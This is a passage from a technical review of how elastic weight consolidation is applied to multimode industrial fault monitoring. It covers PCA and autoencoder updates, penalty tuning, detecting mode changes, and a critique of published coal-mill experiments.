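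Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in the 2022 paper by dropping the condition PᵀP = I. Setting the derivative of the penalized likelihood to zero then gives a Sylvester equation, a linear matrix equation of the form AX + XB = C. Standard software solves it exactly, even with a sensor-by-sensor matrix.

### Descent without a guarantee of the best solution

The PCA-EWC paper states that the iteration reaches the global optimum, but the theory of difference-of-convex programming doesn't guarantee this. *DC approximation approaches for sparse optimization* (2014) explains that the method's "global convergence" means convergence from any starting point, so the iteration may still end somewhere other than the global optimum. According to *A Unified Framework for Solving a General Class of Nonconvexly Regularized Convex* (2023), the guarantee covers only critical points, where the slopes of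 the two convex functions being subtracted match. For example, if |x| is written as a poorly chosen difference of convex functions, it has a critical point at 1, although its minimum is at 0.

The condition PᵀP = I makes the problem harder because the set of such matrices is not convex. *Semi-Supervised Laplace Learning on Stiefel Manifolds* (2023) notes that quadratic problems on this set can have many local solutions. Nie and colleagues prove that their iteration lowers the objective in every round and ends at a point satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum. They conjecture that this point is the global minimum, because many random starting points led to the same value in their experiments.

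The claim is false for PCA-EWC, which always starts from P₁. Suppose the two-sensor monitor's mode-2 direction were perpendicular to its mode-1 direction. Mode 2 would then vary along P₁ only through noise, so C₂P₁ would equal 0.01P₁. R₀ would be a multiple of P₁ whatever the penalty, so the first update would return P₁ and the algorithm would stop. With a penalty weight of 0.9, a tenth of the mode-2 signal, the true optimum would be 84° from P₁.

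Real data will not produce an exact right angle, but modes that come close to one can make the changes in the early rounds so small that the stopping rule ends the search too soon. Running the update from several starting points, including the plain PCA solution for mode 2, and keeping the result with the lowest J reduces this risk and takes little extra computation.

### The two-sensor monitor after an EWC update

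In the two-sensor example, healthy readings have a variance of 9 along the line in both modes. Λ is therefore the single number 9, and λ = 1 gives the old mode a weight equal to the signal in the new one. The covariance matrix of mode 2 is

C₂ = [3.25 4.32; 4.32 5.77]

and the first round computes

R₀ = C₂P₁ + 9P₁ = (5.19, 6.92) + (7.20, 5.40) = (12.39, 12.32)

With only one direction, the singular value step divides R₀ by its length, 17.47, which gives (0.709, 0.705). The second round gives (0.7076, 0.7066), and later rounds don't change the first four decimals. The new direction is 8.1° from the mode-1 line and 8.2° from the mode-2 line.

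Healthy readings no longer lie on the kept line in either mode. In mode 2, their distance from it has a standard deviation of

√(0.142² × 3² + 0.1²) = 0.438

so step 6 sets the 99% limit at a distance of 1.13. In terms of SPE the limit is 1.27, about 19 times the original 0.066. In mode 1 the standard deviation is 0.434, and 0.9% of healthy samples exceed the limit, compared with 76% after plain retraining. An ordinary reading of (2.4, 1.8), which scored 0.71 on the plain refit, now scores 0.18.

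A fault of size 1 perpendicular to the mode's own line moves a reading 0.99 away from the new direction, which is still inside the limit. The monitor detects only about 38% of such faulty samples in either mode, whereas two separate models would detect nearly all of them. The AUROC is 0.90 in both modes. A fault must reach size 1.9 before the monitor detects 95% of faulty samples, compared with 0.42 for a separate model.

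The update has helped in mode 1, where the AUROC was 0.67 after plain retraining, but the monitor has lost most of its sensitivity to small faults in mode 2. A plant that seldom returns to mode 1 might be better off with plain retraining. Changing λ would only move the line towards one mode and away from the other.

This result comes from the model's size rather than from EWC. PCA on the pooled data of both modes, which involves no forgetting, puts its direction exactly halfway and also detects 38%. Any single model too small to hold both modes can only split the error between them. EWC also leaves a fixed-size model with less room for new tasks over time. *NORACL* (2026) shows that the share of each new task a simple linear network can store declines as a power of the number of tasks so far.

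### Keeping spare directions

A monitor with enough directions to represent both modes does much better. For example, we can add a third sensor that records only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and keep two directions instead of one. After mode 1, P₁ contains the mode-1 line and one noise direction, and the entries of Λ are 9.01 and 0.01. EWC therefore penalizes changes to the first column heavily and changes to the second very little. In the best P, the first column stays on the mode-1 line and the second rotates until the two columns span the plane that contains both modes' lines. Healthy SPE then returns to the noise level in both modes.

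A penalty with the same weight on both columns would resist that turn, so weighting each direction by its importance matters here. This also suggests keeping more directions in mode 1 than the 95% rule requires if operators expect other modes later, because the published procedure fixes l and cannot add directions afterwards.

However, with spare directions, T² must detect some faults that SPE would otherwise detect. The size-1 fault now lies inside the kept plane, where SPE cannot detect it, but T² can if V comes from mode 1. The variance at right angles to the mode-1 line is only 0.01, so the fault adds about 100 to T², which has a limit of 9.2.

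With V from mode 2, as in step 7 of the published procedure, about 72% of healthy mode-1 samples would raise an alarm, even though the loading matrix in this case still fits mode 1 perfectly. Engineers should therefore store V and the T² limit for each mode, or estimate V again from healthy samples when a mode returns. For two directions, V is only three numbers, and the monitor can switch it together with the means and standard deviations.

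### The same update for an autoencoder

An autoencoder needs no singular value step because its weights do not have to be orthonormal. The EWC penalty is added to the training loss, as in van de Ven's definition, and gradient descent minimizes the sum.

1. Train the network on scaled normal data from mode 1 until the loss stops falling, and save a copy of the weights, θ*.
2. Use about 500 of those samples to compute Aᵢ for each weight i, the squared response of the reconstruction to that weight. This is the true Fisher information multiplied by σ².
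3. Store θ* and the Aᵢ, and delete the training data.
4. In mode 2, collect and scale normal data, start from θ*, and train with the loss given below.
5. Compute the control limit on mode-2 samples that were not part of the training, then score the test data of every mode.

The loss for step 4 is

L(θ) = (1/m) avg ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/m) Σᵢ Aᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where avg is the average over a batch. The noise variance σ² has cancelled here too, so engineers don't need to estimate it. The factor 1/m matters because most software averages the squared error over sensors. Leaving it out of the penalty makes λ 52 times as strong on a plant with 52 sensors.

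The penalty does not depend on the data, so the loss for every batch includes the full penalty. Training starts at θ = θ*, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so the first step is the same as in plain retraining. The penalty takes effect only once the weights move away from θ*.

The formula for Aᵢ assumes a squared-error loss. *Continual Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Continuous Auditing of Financial Accounting* (2021) tested EWC over ten successive batches of data on an autoencoder that detects unusual journal entries. It used binary cross-entropy instead. With that loss, the true Fisher divides each output's squared response by x̂(1 − x̂) before summing over the outputs.

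The Fisher matrix is no longer exactly diagonal when PCA is replaced with an autoencoder, because a network's weights interact across layers. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* describes a method that implicitly approximates the full Fisher matrix and led to about as much forgetting as a penalty that uses the matrix itself. An autoencoder updated with the usual diagonal penalty needs testing on mode 1, even if the PCA version worked well.

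A nonlinear network can reconstruct the same sensors differently in different modes if something in its input identifies the mode. *TARD* (2025), a method for adapting fault detectors to new operating conditions, separates control variables, which set the conditions, from the measurements that respond to them. It treats a shift in the control variables as a new condition, not necessarily a fault.

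Control variables also work well with EWC. If the set point for the mill's outlet temperature is an input centred on its mode-1 value, it is zero for every mode-1 sample, so the weights leading out of it do not affect the mode-1 reconstructions. EWC therefore gives them zero importance and leaves them free to change. In mode 2 the input is no longer zero, so training can use these weights to shift the hidden units without changing the model's output in mode 1. This works only if the set point keeps the same scaling in all modes, because centring it again in mode 2 would return it to zero.

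## When to update, how strong a penalty, and how many modes

An EWC update starts when engineers decide that the plant has entered a new mode. They then save θ* and compute the importances. If they do this a day late, the importances partly describe the new mode. If they declare a new mode at every small change in load, the importances grow with each declaration, and the monitor soon becomes too constrained to learn.

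Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) point out in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* that EWC relies on task boundaries, which slowly drifting conditions lack. A switch of coal is abrupt, but the composition of a single coal also drifts, because the surroundings affect it and operators cannot mix it evenly, as Zhang and colleagues note in their 2021 paper on cointegration. The penalty can still help when conditions drift. When Chua and colleagues gradually varied the mass of a simulated walking robot, EWC did better than methods that only kept the network adaptable. But engineers facing slow drift need some other rule for when to consolidate, such as a fixed interval.

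### How to tell that a new mode has begun

The simplest evidence of a mode switch is a record of what the operators did. A changed set point, a new product order or a coal delivery dates the switch to within minutes and doesn't depend on the sensors that the monitor checks for faults.

Without such a record, engineers can look for a change in the sensors' means and standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues identified modes this way in the original PCA-EWC paper, assuming that each mode is steady and the plant moves quickly between them. If successive readings were independent, the mean of 20 readings would have a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation would be obvious. But readings a minute apart are correlated, so a real test needs a longer window. The larger problem is that a fault also shifts means, so this test doesn't distinguish a fault from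 a new mode.

Deng and colleagues say that most existing methods fail to identify newly emerging modes. Their method adds an "unknown" class to the known modes. It assigns a sample to that class only if the classifier is less certain which known mode fits the sample than it was for any sample already assigned to a known mode.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive monitoring for multimode nonstationary processes using cointegration analysis*, try to separate new modes from faults automatically. Sensors are cointegrated if each one wanders but some fixed combination of them stays steady. Suppose a mill takes 1.5 tonnes of air per tonne of coal. Coal and air flow both rise and fall with the load, but air minus 1.5 times coal stays near zero. The model behind the method is

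Δxₜ = Σⱼ Dⱼ Δxₜ₋ⱼ + Υ Bᵀ xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where xₜ is the vector of readings at time t, Δxₜ is its change since the previous sample, and εₜ is noise. The matrices Dⱼ describe how recent changes carry over into the next one. The columns of B are the steady combinations, and Υ sets how strongly each sensor moves back when a combination departs from its usual value.

This model gives two statistics. The static one measures how far the steady combinations, together with a few controlled variables that depend on the mode, lie from their usual values. The dynamic one measures the error in predicting each sensor's next change from its recent changes. If either passes its limit, the long-run relationship has broken. If the dynamic statistic then returns to normal, the method treats the change as a new mode. Otherwise, it raises a fault alarm. The method assumes that a different coal changes the balance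 between air and coal but the controllers still work and the plant settles, whereas a fault keeps disturbing the plant's short-term behaviour.

After declaring a new mode, the method adds the previous mode's Fisher information to the stored importances, collects a few normal samples and retrains. It then updates the model with each new normal sample, so the first batch can be small. Engineers still have to use their knowledge of the plant to sort the variables into groups beforehand.

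The rule misclassifies a constant sensor error as a new mode because the dynamic statistic uses only changes in the readings, not their levels. When the error begins, the readings jump once and then vary as before. The static statistic stays high, but the dynamic one returns to normal within a few samples, which the rule treats as a new mode.

### Separating control inputs from measurements

Sun and Fink (2025) describe a different approach, TARD, in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*. An autoencoder receives both control variables and sensor measurements but reconstructs only the measurements, so an unfamiliar control setting does not by itself raise the score. When conditions change, the autoencoder stays frozen, and a small second network uses a limited set of healthy samples to learn a correction to add to the reconstruction.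 This network takes only the control variables as input, so a fault that appears only in the measurements cannot influence the correction. The network keeps adapting during operation by recalculating the mean and variance of its internal signals on each new batch.

Sun and Fink tested this on data from two test rigs that carry air and liquids together. One comparison method, AdaBN, recalculates internal means and variances from all the variables, including faulty readings. For a gradual air leak, the F1 score was 0.62 with no adaptation, 0.36 with AdaBN and 0.76 with TARD, which fits the concern that adapting to unlabelled batches trains the model to treat the fault as normal. AdaBN helped with a diverted flow, where F1 was 0.11 with no adaptation, 0.51 with AdaBN and 0.69 with TARD. A few of TARD's gains come from a better-placed limit. For a blocked air line, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.70,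 but the AUROC stayed at 0.61, so the model's scores separated faulty samples from healthy ones no better than before.

The split is safest for set points that people choose. Sun and Fink also count controller-adjusted variables as settings, and these can respond to faults. If an air leak cools a coal mill, for example, the controller opens the hot-air damper. A method that treats the damper position as a setting would then adapt to the leak as if it were a new operating condition.

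TARD also adapts to every batch in the same way, however small the shift. Sun and Fink suggest retraining the second network only after a significant shift, which would again require a way to detect one.

### When a fault passes for a mode

Suppose the two-sensor monitor enters mode 2 with a fault already present, a constant shift of size 1 at right angles to the mode-2 line. The engineers compute new means from the first samples, as the procedure requires. The means absorb the whole shift, so the faulty readings look normal and no alarm sounds. The shift doesn't affect the loading matrix, because PCA uses centred data. When maintenance staff later repair the fault, healthy readings lie 1 unit from the line. About 38% of them raise an alarm if the model was updated with EWC at λ = 1, and nearly all do if it was plainly refitted.

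A fault whose effect grows with the load does more lasting damage. It changes the correlations, so the update turns P towards the faulty pattern. A plain refit on the next mode would remove this error, but EWC computes importances from the faulty data and protects the faulty pattern in later updates. After three equally weighted modes, the faulty one still has a third of the total weight. If the engineers stored only the sum of the importances, they cannot subtract the faulty mode's share.

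A settled fault and a new mode can look identical in the sensor data, so the decision should also use what the operators know:

| Did set points or raw material change? | Does short-term behaviour settle? | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | New mode | Collect data and update |
| Yes | No | Slow changeover, or a fault during it | Wait, then inspect |
| No | Yes | Sensor error, settled fault or unrecorded change of material | Inspect before any update |
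| No | No | Fault | Raise the alarm |

Engineers can also use a new model before they consolidate it. They keep the old parameters, limits and importances until an inspection confirms that the plant was healthy, and only then add the new mode's importances. Waiting for a new model has a drawback too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate model monitors the plant while engineers gather data for a full retraining. Gathering that data took 18 hours for one fault in the original PCA-EWC study.

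### Choosing the penalty strength

Researchers usually choose λ by testing several values on all tasks. In a plant, that requires data from the old mode, which EWC is supposed to make unnecessary. Skipping the search is risky because good values vary widely. *NORACL* (2026) set λ to 500, 2,000 and 5,000 for three sets of digit tasks on the same kind of small network. The review *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* reports that penalty methods need careful tuning to balance forgetting against rigidity, and that they break down as tasks become less compatible.

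The most reliable way to choose λ is to keep a small reference set from each mode. Five hundred samples from nine sensors are only 4,500 numbers. The engineers run the update with several values of λ and score the reference samples each time. They take the smallest λ that keeps the old mode's false alarms acceptable, after checking that artificial faults still raise alarms. With 500 healthy samples and a 1% limit, they should expect five false alarms, give or take two, so they can detect a rise to 3% but not to 1.5%. This method requires keeping old data, which the engineers could also use for replay.

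Setting λ from prior knowledge requires no old data. The PCA-EWC paper says that λ is generally set this way but gives no procedure. One follows from the derivation. The penalty approximates the average loss on the old mode, so λ is the weight of the old mode relative to the new one. If a station expects to burn the first coal for 20% of its hours and the second for 80%, λ should be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. This works only if the importances have the right scale. If they are a hundred times too small, the penalty is a hundred times too weak, and without old data nobody would notice before the old mode returns.

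A third option is to limit how far the old mode's scores may drift. Wiest derives EWC from the requirement that new training leave chosen behaviour unchanged, so λ can be seen as the strength of the penalty for breaking that requirement. For an autoencoder, the sum Σᵢ Aᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² estimates how much the old mode's average SPE has risen, and it uses only stored numbers. The engineers set the largest rise they will accept and increase λ until the estimate falls below it.

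In the two-sensor monitor, the estimated increase in mode 1's average SPE is about 9φ², where φ is the angle in radians by which the kept direction has turned. The average was 0.01. If the engineers allow it to double, the direction can turn by up to 1.9°, which requires a λ of about 7.2. About 7% of healthy mode-1 samples then exceed the original limit and raise an alarm. In mode 2, the monitor detects only about 10% of size-1 faults at this λ, compared with 38% at λ = 1.

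As the example shows, the bound does not measure how much the penalty reduces performance on the new mode, so the engineers have to check that on mode-2 data. The bound also depends on the same approximation as the penalty, so if the diagonal importances miss interactions between weights, the true drift can be several times larger than the estimate.

### Separate penalties or one running penalty

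The two-mode derivation doesn't specify how to handle a third mode. The engineers could add one penalty for each old mode, each pulling towards the parameters saved after that mode, or keep a single penalty that pulls towards the most recently saved parameters and uses the sum of all the importances. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) lists both as established options.

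In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues described using separate penalties for earlier tasks, and Huszár objected that this counts the earliest data twice. The parameters saved after mode 2 are already a compromise between modes 1 and 2, because a penalty kept them near the mode-1 solution. A penalty centred on them therefore also protects mode 1, and a separate mode-1 penalty protects it again.

A one-parameter example shows the size of the error. Suppose three modes are equally important and the parameter's best values for them are 0, 1 and 2. Joint training on all three would give 1. With EWC at λ = 1, the parameter is 0 after mode 1 and 0.5 after mode 2. In mode 3, separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5, combined with new data whose best value is 2, give (0 + 0.5 + 2)/3 ≈ 0.83. Mode 1 gets half of the total weight, mode 2 a sixth and mode 3 a third. A single penalty of double strength centred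 on 0.5 gives (2 × 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1, the same as joint training.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 that their penalty was empirically valid. But Huszár had already pointed out that a larger λ for later tasks can offset the bias, so a study that tunes λ automatically may get good results without revealing it. Loke and colleagues found that EWC protected the first task best in their replication. Double counting would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes.

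Huszár also showed that separate penalties can avoid the bias if their centres are moved. With equal importances, the corrected centre for mode 2 is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, which is mode 2's own best value. Separate penalties take more storage, but for an autoencoder with 34,000 weights and six modes they need only about 400,000 numbers. Each penalty also gives an estimate of how far its own mode has drifted. The engineers can delete a single penalty if they discover that its data contained a fault, or replace it when the mode returns with fresh data. With a running sum, updating every time the first coal returns would count that coal repeatedly.

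### The importance recursion over three modes

The running penalty after mode n is

½ Σᵢ Ωₙ,ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ₙ,ᵢ)², with Ωₙ = Ωₙ₋₁ + λₙFₙ

where θ*ₙ are the parameters after mode n, Fₙ is that mode's Fisher information and Ω₀ = 0. The PCA-EWC paper extends its method to many modes with this recursion, apart from where it places the factor of ½.

This example extends the two-parameter example from the explanation of the penalty to a third mode. The first mode has its best parameters at (1, 1), with importances of 10 and 0.1. The second has them at (3, 3) and the third at (5, 5), with all importances equal to 1. Every λ is 1.

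1. After mode 1, θ* = (1, 1) and Ω₁ = (10, 0.1).
2. Mode 2 moves the parameters to (1.18, 2.82), and Ω₂ = (11, 1.1).
3. Mode 3 moves the first parameter to (11 × 1.18 + 5)/12 = 1.50 and the second to (1.1 × 2.82 + 5)/2.1 = 3.86. Ω₃ is (12, 2.1).

| Update on mode 3 | Parameters | Mode-1 loss | Mode-2 loss | Mode-3 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | (5.00, 5.00) | 80.8 | 4.00 | 0 |
| One running penalty | (1.50, 3.86) | 1.66 | 1.49 | 6.78 |
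| Separate, uncorrected penalties | (1.35, 3.77) | 0.99 | 1.66 | 7.42 |
| Running penalty, old importances halved | (1.73, 3.88) | 3.06 | 1.20 | 5.98 |

The running penalty again gives exactly the same solution as joint training, because all three losses are quadratic. The uncorrected penalties favour mode 1 at the expense of the other two.

For the PCA penalty with one importance per direction, mode 2 contributes P₂ᵀC₂P₂, where P₂ is the loading matrix after the second update. This is the matrix V the engineers have already computed for T². V is not diagonal, so from the second mode on they must store a full l × l matrix. The singular value step works as before.

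### Letting old importances fade

The last row of the table halves the old importances before adding the new ones, which frees the model to fit recent modes and weakens its memory of mode 1. This variant is called online EWC. *NORACL* credits it to a 2018 study and uses the form

F̃ₜ = αF̃ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)Fₜ

with α = 0.9. Each task then loses a tenth of its weight with every task that follows, so after ten tasks the first counts 39% as much as the tenth. The weights never add up to more than 1, which keeps the penalty from growing indefinitely.

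The decay makes sense if old modes are unlikely to return, for example after the station stops buying a particular coal. It is a poor choice for a rare mode that does return, such as burning a certain fuel for a few weeks each winter, because several updates may pass before the mode returns.

### Why a fixed-size model grows stiffer

Without decay, the importances only increase. *NORACL* derives what this does to learning in a network that has to memorize one random pattern after another. The network has M hidden units feeding one output, and each pattern adds an importance of 1/M to every output weight. By pattern t the total is t/M, and the network minimizes

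½(Wx − y)² + ½(t/M)‖W − W_old‖²

where x holds the hidden units' activity, scaled to length 1, and y is the correct output. Setting the derivative to zero shows that training removes only a share of the error on the new pattern:

share learned = 1 / (t/M + 1)

With 100 hidden units, the share is 91% at the tenth pattern, 50% at the hundredth and 10% at the nine-hundredth. Once t is much larger than M, the share follows a power law, roughly M/t.

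The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's parameters when modes disagree about them. With equal importances and λ = 1, the sixth mode moves such a parameter only a sixth of the way towards its own best value. Joint training on all six modes would put it in the same place, so the stiffness is appropriate if the modes matter equally, although one parameter still cannot take six different values. With λ = 4 for every mode, which follows if the first data set is four times as large as each later one needs to be, the sixth mode moves the parameter only 1/21 of the way. A λ that worked for two modes can therefore be far too high for six.

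Experiments in *NORACL* suggest that network size matters most when tasks have little in common. On ten digit tasks with differently shuffled pixels, EWC networks with about 13,000, 25,000 and 51,000 parameters reached 44.0%, 60.3% and 76.0% average accuracy. On five tasks that each used a different pair of unshuffled digits, the same networks reached 71.6%, 72.8% and 70.0%, so extra parameters did not help.

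The derivation doesn't fully explain these results because it adds up the importances, while the experiments use the version with decay, in which the total levels off. Even so, accuracy declined for every network in a test with 50 shuffled-pixel tasks.

*NORACL* adds units when a layer runs out of capacity. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so the network's output does not change at first, and their importances start at zero, so they can learn freely. The growing network reached 79.9% accuracy on the ten shuffled-pixel tasks with about 48,000 parameters. In the 50-task test it beat the two fixed-size networks, but its accuracy was only about 48%. An autoencoder for monitoring could grow in the same way, but a PCA monitor would need extra directions, which the published update does not allow.

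### Why the order of modes matters

The PCA-EWC paper states that the method is more reliable for recent modes than for early ones, although the order hardly matters between neighbouring modes because they share most of their structure. The running penalty is not designed to favour recent modes. For example, if the two-sensor monitor learns a third mode whose line lies another 16° beyond the second's, the monitor's direction ends 16.0° from the first mode's line and 16.5° from the third's.

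The model forgets the early modes most because approximation errors accumulate. EWC measures mode 1's importances only once, at the parameters that suited mode 1. Each update moves the model further from those parameters, and the quadratic approximation becomes less accurate. An importance that is too low allows a little damage at every update, and by the sixth mode the first has been through five updates and the fifth through only one. Decaying the older importances adds to this effect by design.

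Engineers rarely control the order in which a plant changes modes, but they can reduce the number of updates. If the archive already covers several modes when they build the monitor, they should train on all of them together and use EWC only for modes that appear later.

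## What experiments on monitoring show

The case for EWC in monitoring has so far rested on algebra and on models with two or three sensors. Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiments, testing PCA-EWC on simulated data and on records from the coal mill at Zhoushan. Their main results strongly favour EWC, but parts of the experimental design weaken this evidence.

### A simulated return to the first mode

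The simulated process has eight sensors, and each reading is a fixed mixture of three hidden source signals plus a little noise. Zhang and colleagues fitted PCA to 1,000 normal samples from mode 1, updated it on 1,000 from mode 2, and then switched the process back to mode 1. Each test record had 1,000 samples, with a fault starting at the 501st. The fault was a jump of 0.1 in one sensor, the same jump in another, or a drift that grew by 0.002 per sample. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

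| Monitor | Tested on | False alarms (first fault) | Drifting fault, samples detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA trained on mode 1 | Mode 1 | under 0.01% | 98.8% |
| PCA-EWC after mode 2 | Mode 2 | 0% | 95.5% |
| PCA-EWC after mode 2 | Mode 1 | 2.5% | 95.9% |
| Plain PCA refitted on mode 2 | Mode 1 | 44.4% | 99.4% |

All of these monitors detected every sample with a jump, so they differ mainly in their false alarms. The false alarm rate in the returning mode also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points for plain PCA and 7 for PCA-EWC.

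A loading matrix that no longer fits the old mode probably does not explain the 44%, because the simulated modes differ only in their averages. The first source, for example, varies between −10 and −9.7 in mode 1 and between −6 and −5.7 in mode 2. The other two sources also keep their spread, and the mixture never changes, so the sensors have the same covariance matrix in both modes. Refitting on mode 2 should therefore reproduce the mode-1 loading matrix, apart from sampling error.

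Another published result supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues tested the updated monitor on a fourth data set, which had different averages from the others and was not used in training. The false alarm rate was 2.47% with a standard deviation of 6.81 points, both the same as for mode 1.

The false alarms probably come from the scaling. The noise is tiny, so healthy samples lie almost exactly within the directions the model keeps. When mode 1 returns, the standard deviations estimated from its new samples differ slightly from those used to compute the loading matrix. This scales each sensor's readings by a slightly wrong factor, which is enough to push healthy samples past a tight limit.

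PCA-EWC may have coped better simply because its SPE limit was looser. The penalty stops P from fitting mode 2 perfectly, which raises the limit and makes scaling errors less likely to exceed it. The results for the drifting fault fit this explanation, since the original mode-1 monitor raised its first alarm when the drift had reached about 0.012, while PCA-EWC did so at about 0.035. The refitted PCA monitor's published delay of 17.7 samples must be an error, because that monitor missed fewer than three faulty samples per record on average.

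A mixture of PCA models trained on the pooled data of both modes did about as well as EWC on the returning mode, raising false alarms on 1.8% of healthy samples and detecting 97% of faulty ones. Its false alarm rate also varied much less between repetitions than EWC's, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On the fourth data set, which came from a mode the model had not been trained on, it raised false alarms on 51% of healthy samples. This was not forgetting, though Zhang and colleagues count it as such. Of the other two baselines, recursive PCA, which adapts to each new sample, raised an alarm on every healthy sample, and a Gaussian mixture model did so on 23% of them in mode 1.

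### Real faults in the coal mill

The mill data contain real faults, and their correlations differ between modes. Zhang and colleagues studied outlet-temperature faults and separator faults separately. For each, they trained a model on mode 1, updated it on mode 2, and tested it on a third mode without training on it.

| Monitor | Tested on | Temperature: detected / false alarms / delay | Separator: detected / false alarms / delay |
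|---|---|---|---|
| PCA trained on mode 1 | Mode 1 | 99.95% / 3.2% / 1 min | 100% / 0% / 0 min |
| PCA-EWC after mode 2 | Mode 2 | 99.5% / 0% / 3 min | 100% / 3.7% / 0 min |
| PCA-EWC after mode 2 | Mode 3 | 98.4% / 0% / 0 min | 88.6% / 0% / 7 min |
| Plain PCA refitted on mode 2 | Mode 3 | 100% / 91.0% / – | 100% / 23.3% / – |

The study's strongest evidence for EWC comes from the temperature fault, where the refitted monitor raised alarms in 569 of the 625 healthy minutes of mode 3 and PCA-EWC raised none.

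Mode 3 was a new mode that resembled mode 1, but its faults were caused by an air leak instead of burning coal dust, and by heavy vibration instead of an electrical short circuit. The leading PCA directions of modes 1 and 3 were similar, while those of mode 2 were different. The obvious alternative was therefore to keep the mode-1 loading matrix and rescale the data, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. If it had worked equally well, the plant would have needed only a bank of two models and no penalty.

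The separator result is harder to interpret. PCA-EWC missed about 230 of 2,027 faulty minutes and raised no false alarms, whereas the refitted monitor missed no faulty minutes but raised false alarms in 23% of healthy ones. A higher alarm limit might have given the refitted monitor a similar balance. The study does not report the AUROC, which would show which monitor better separates faulty samples from healthy ones.

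The healthy part of the separator record is also only 133 minutes long. A monitor with a true false alarm rate of 2% would still raise no false alarms in 133 independent samples about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues list no training data for mode 3, so the samples used to compute its means and standard deviations probably came from the start of the same record. If so, they measured the false alarm rate partly on the data used for scaling.

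The study uses only one sequence of modes for each group of faults and gives no value for λ, so the results do not show how much the outcome depends on tuning. Zhang and colleagues also ran three other methods on the mill data, but the labels in their tables are inconsistent, so it is unclear which figures belong to which method.

### Testing every old mode again

A later study by Zhang and colleagues, first published in 2022, tests forgetting more directly. The researchers took three modes in sequence and, after the last update, rescored the test records from modes 1 and 2, including their faults.

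The monitor uses slow feature analysis, which looks for hidden signals that change as slowly as possible. The model is

xₜ = V yₜ + noise, yₜ = Λ yₜ₋₁ + noise

where xₜ holds the sensor readings, yₜ the slow signals, V the weights that turn those signals into readings, and Λ the rate at which each signal carries over to the next sample. (This Λ has nothing to do with the PCA eigenvalues that share its symbol.) EWC penalizes changes to V and Λ. Besides T² and SPE, the monitor computes a third statistic, S², from the change in the slow signals between one sample and the next. Operators get a fault alarm only if S² passes its limit. If only T² or SPE does, they check for a new operating point.

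On the coal mill, the researchers used 2,520 normal samples from mode 1 but only 540 from each later mode. After the update on mode 3, the two old modes gave these results:

| Old mode and statistic | False alarms with EWC | False alarms with plain retraining | Detected with EWC | Detected with plain retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1, T² | 1.0% | 66.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Mode 1, SPE | 0% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
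| Mode 1, S² | 10.9% | 9.6% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| Mode 2, T² | 7.9% | 79.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Mode 2, SPE | 0.2% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Mode 2, S² | 0.9% | 0.2% | 95.3% | 91.8% |

Severe forgetting appeared only in T². SPE was nearly perfect on both old modes even after plain retraining. On S², which decides the fault alarm, EWC detected about 4 points more of the faulty samples but raised slightly more false alarms. Some of the false alarms on T² may come from a limit that suited mode 3 but not the older modes. If so, new limits would remove those alarms without EWC's penalty term.

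Another experiment simulated a heated tank in which hot and cold water mix, with a random fault in the water level. Plain retraining on mode 3 caused uneven forgetting. SPE then raised false alarms on 74% of healthy mode-2 samples but only 5.6% of mode-1 samples. With EWC the rates were 5.8% and 0.8%. S² detected 98% to 99% of faulty samples in the old modes with EWC, and 83% without it.

EWC also improved monitoring of the new modes. In the tank, S² detected 0.2% of faulty samples in mode 2 after plain training on 300 samples from that mode, and 98% after training with EWC. In mode 3 of the coal mill, the figures were 54% and 95%. The plain model was trained from scratch on a small data set, whereas the EWC model also drew on what it had learned from a larger one. For a plant that must start monitoring after a few hours in a new mode, this benefit may matter more than the protection of old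 modes.

PCA-EWC, included as a baseline, did better than the newer method on the coal mill. Its detection rate was above 99% in every mode, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 2.4%. But the study did not include a PCA monitor retrained without the penalty, so its results can't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Plants that drift within a mode

Both studies assume that a model fitted once to a mode will suit that mode until it ends. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Adaptive monitoring for multimode nonstationary processes using cointegration analysis*, using longer coal-mill records with 26 variables sampled every 20 seconds while the load kept changing. In two of the three records, the station burned one coal, switched to a second and then returned to the first. Each monitor got only 90 normal samples, or 30 minutes of data, to learn a new mode.

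The 2022 slow-feature monitor with EWC had false alarm rates of 94% to 99% in all three records, because it learned each mode from 90 samples and then stayed fixed. Training it took 5 to 6.5 hours.

The cointegration monitor, which keeps updating itself, did much better. Its best statistic, the dynamic one, detected 96% to 99.8% of faulty samples with 1.4% to 2.0% false alarms, and raised the first alarm in under four minutes. However, that statistic does not use EWC, whose penalty applies only to the slow-feature part of the monitor. The three statistics from that part detected 76% to 98% of faulty samples and took between half an hour and two and a half hours to raise an alarm.

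Even there, the penalty acts only when the model first learns a new mode from its 90 samples. The formulas for the later sample-by-sample updates omit it, so those updates can gradually overwrite what it preserved. The researchers did not test the same monitor without EWC. Recursive PCA combined with EWC, with the same cointegration model for detecting modes, missed every faulty sample in one record but detected 74% to 81% in another and 98% in the third. These results support continuous adaptation but provide little evidence about the effect of EWC.

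Zhang and colleagues conclude that penalty methods suit short-term monitoring of similar modes, and that their monitor's memory would weaken as more diverse modes appear.

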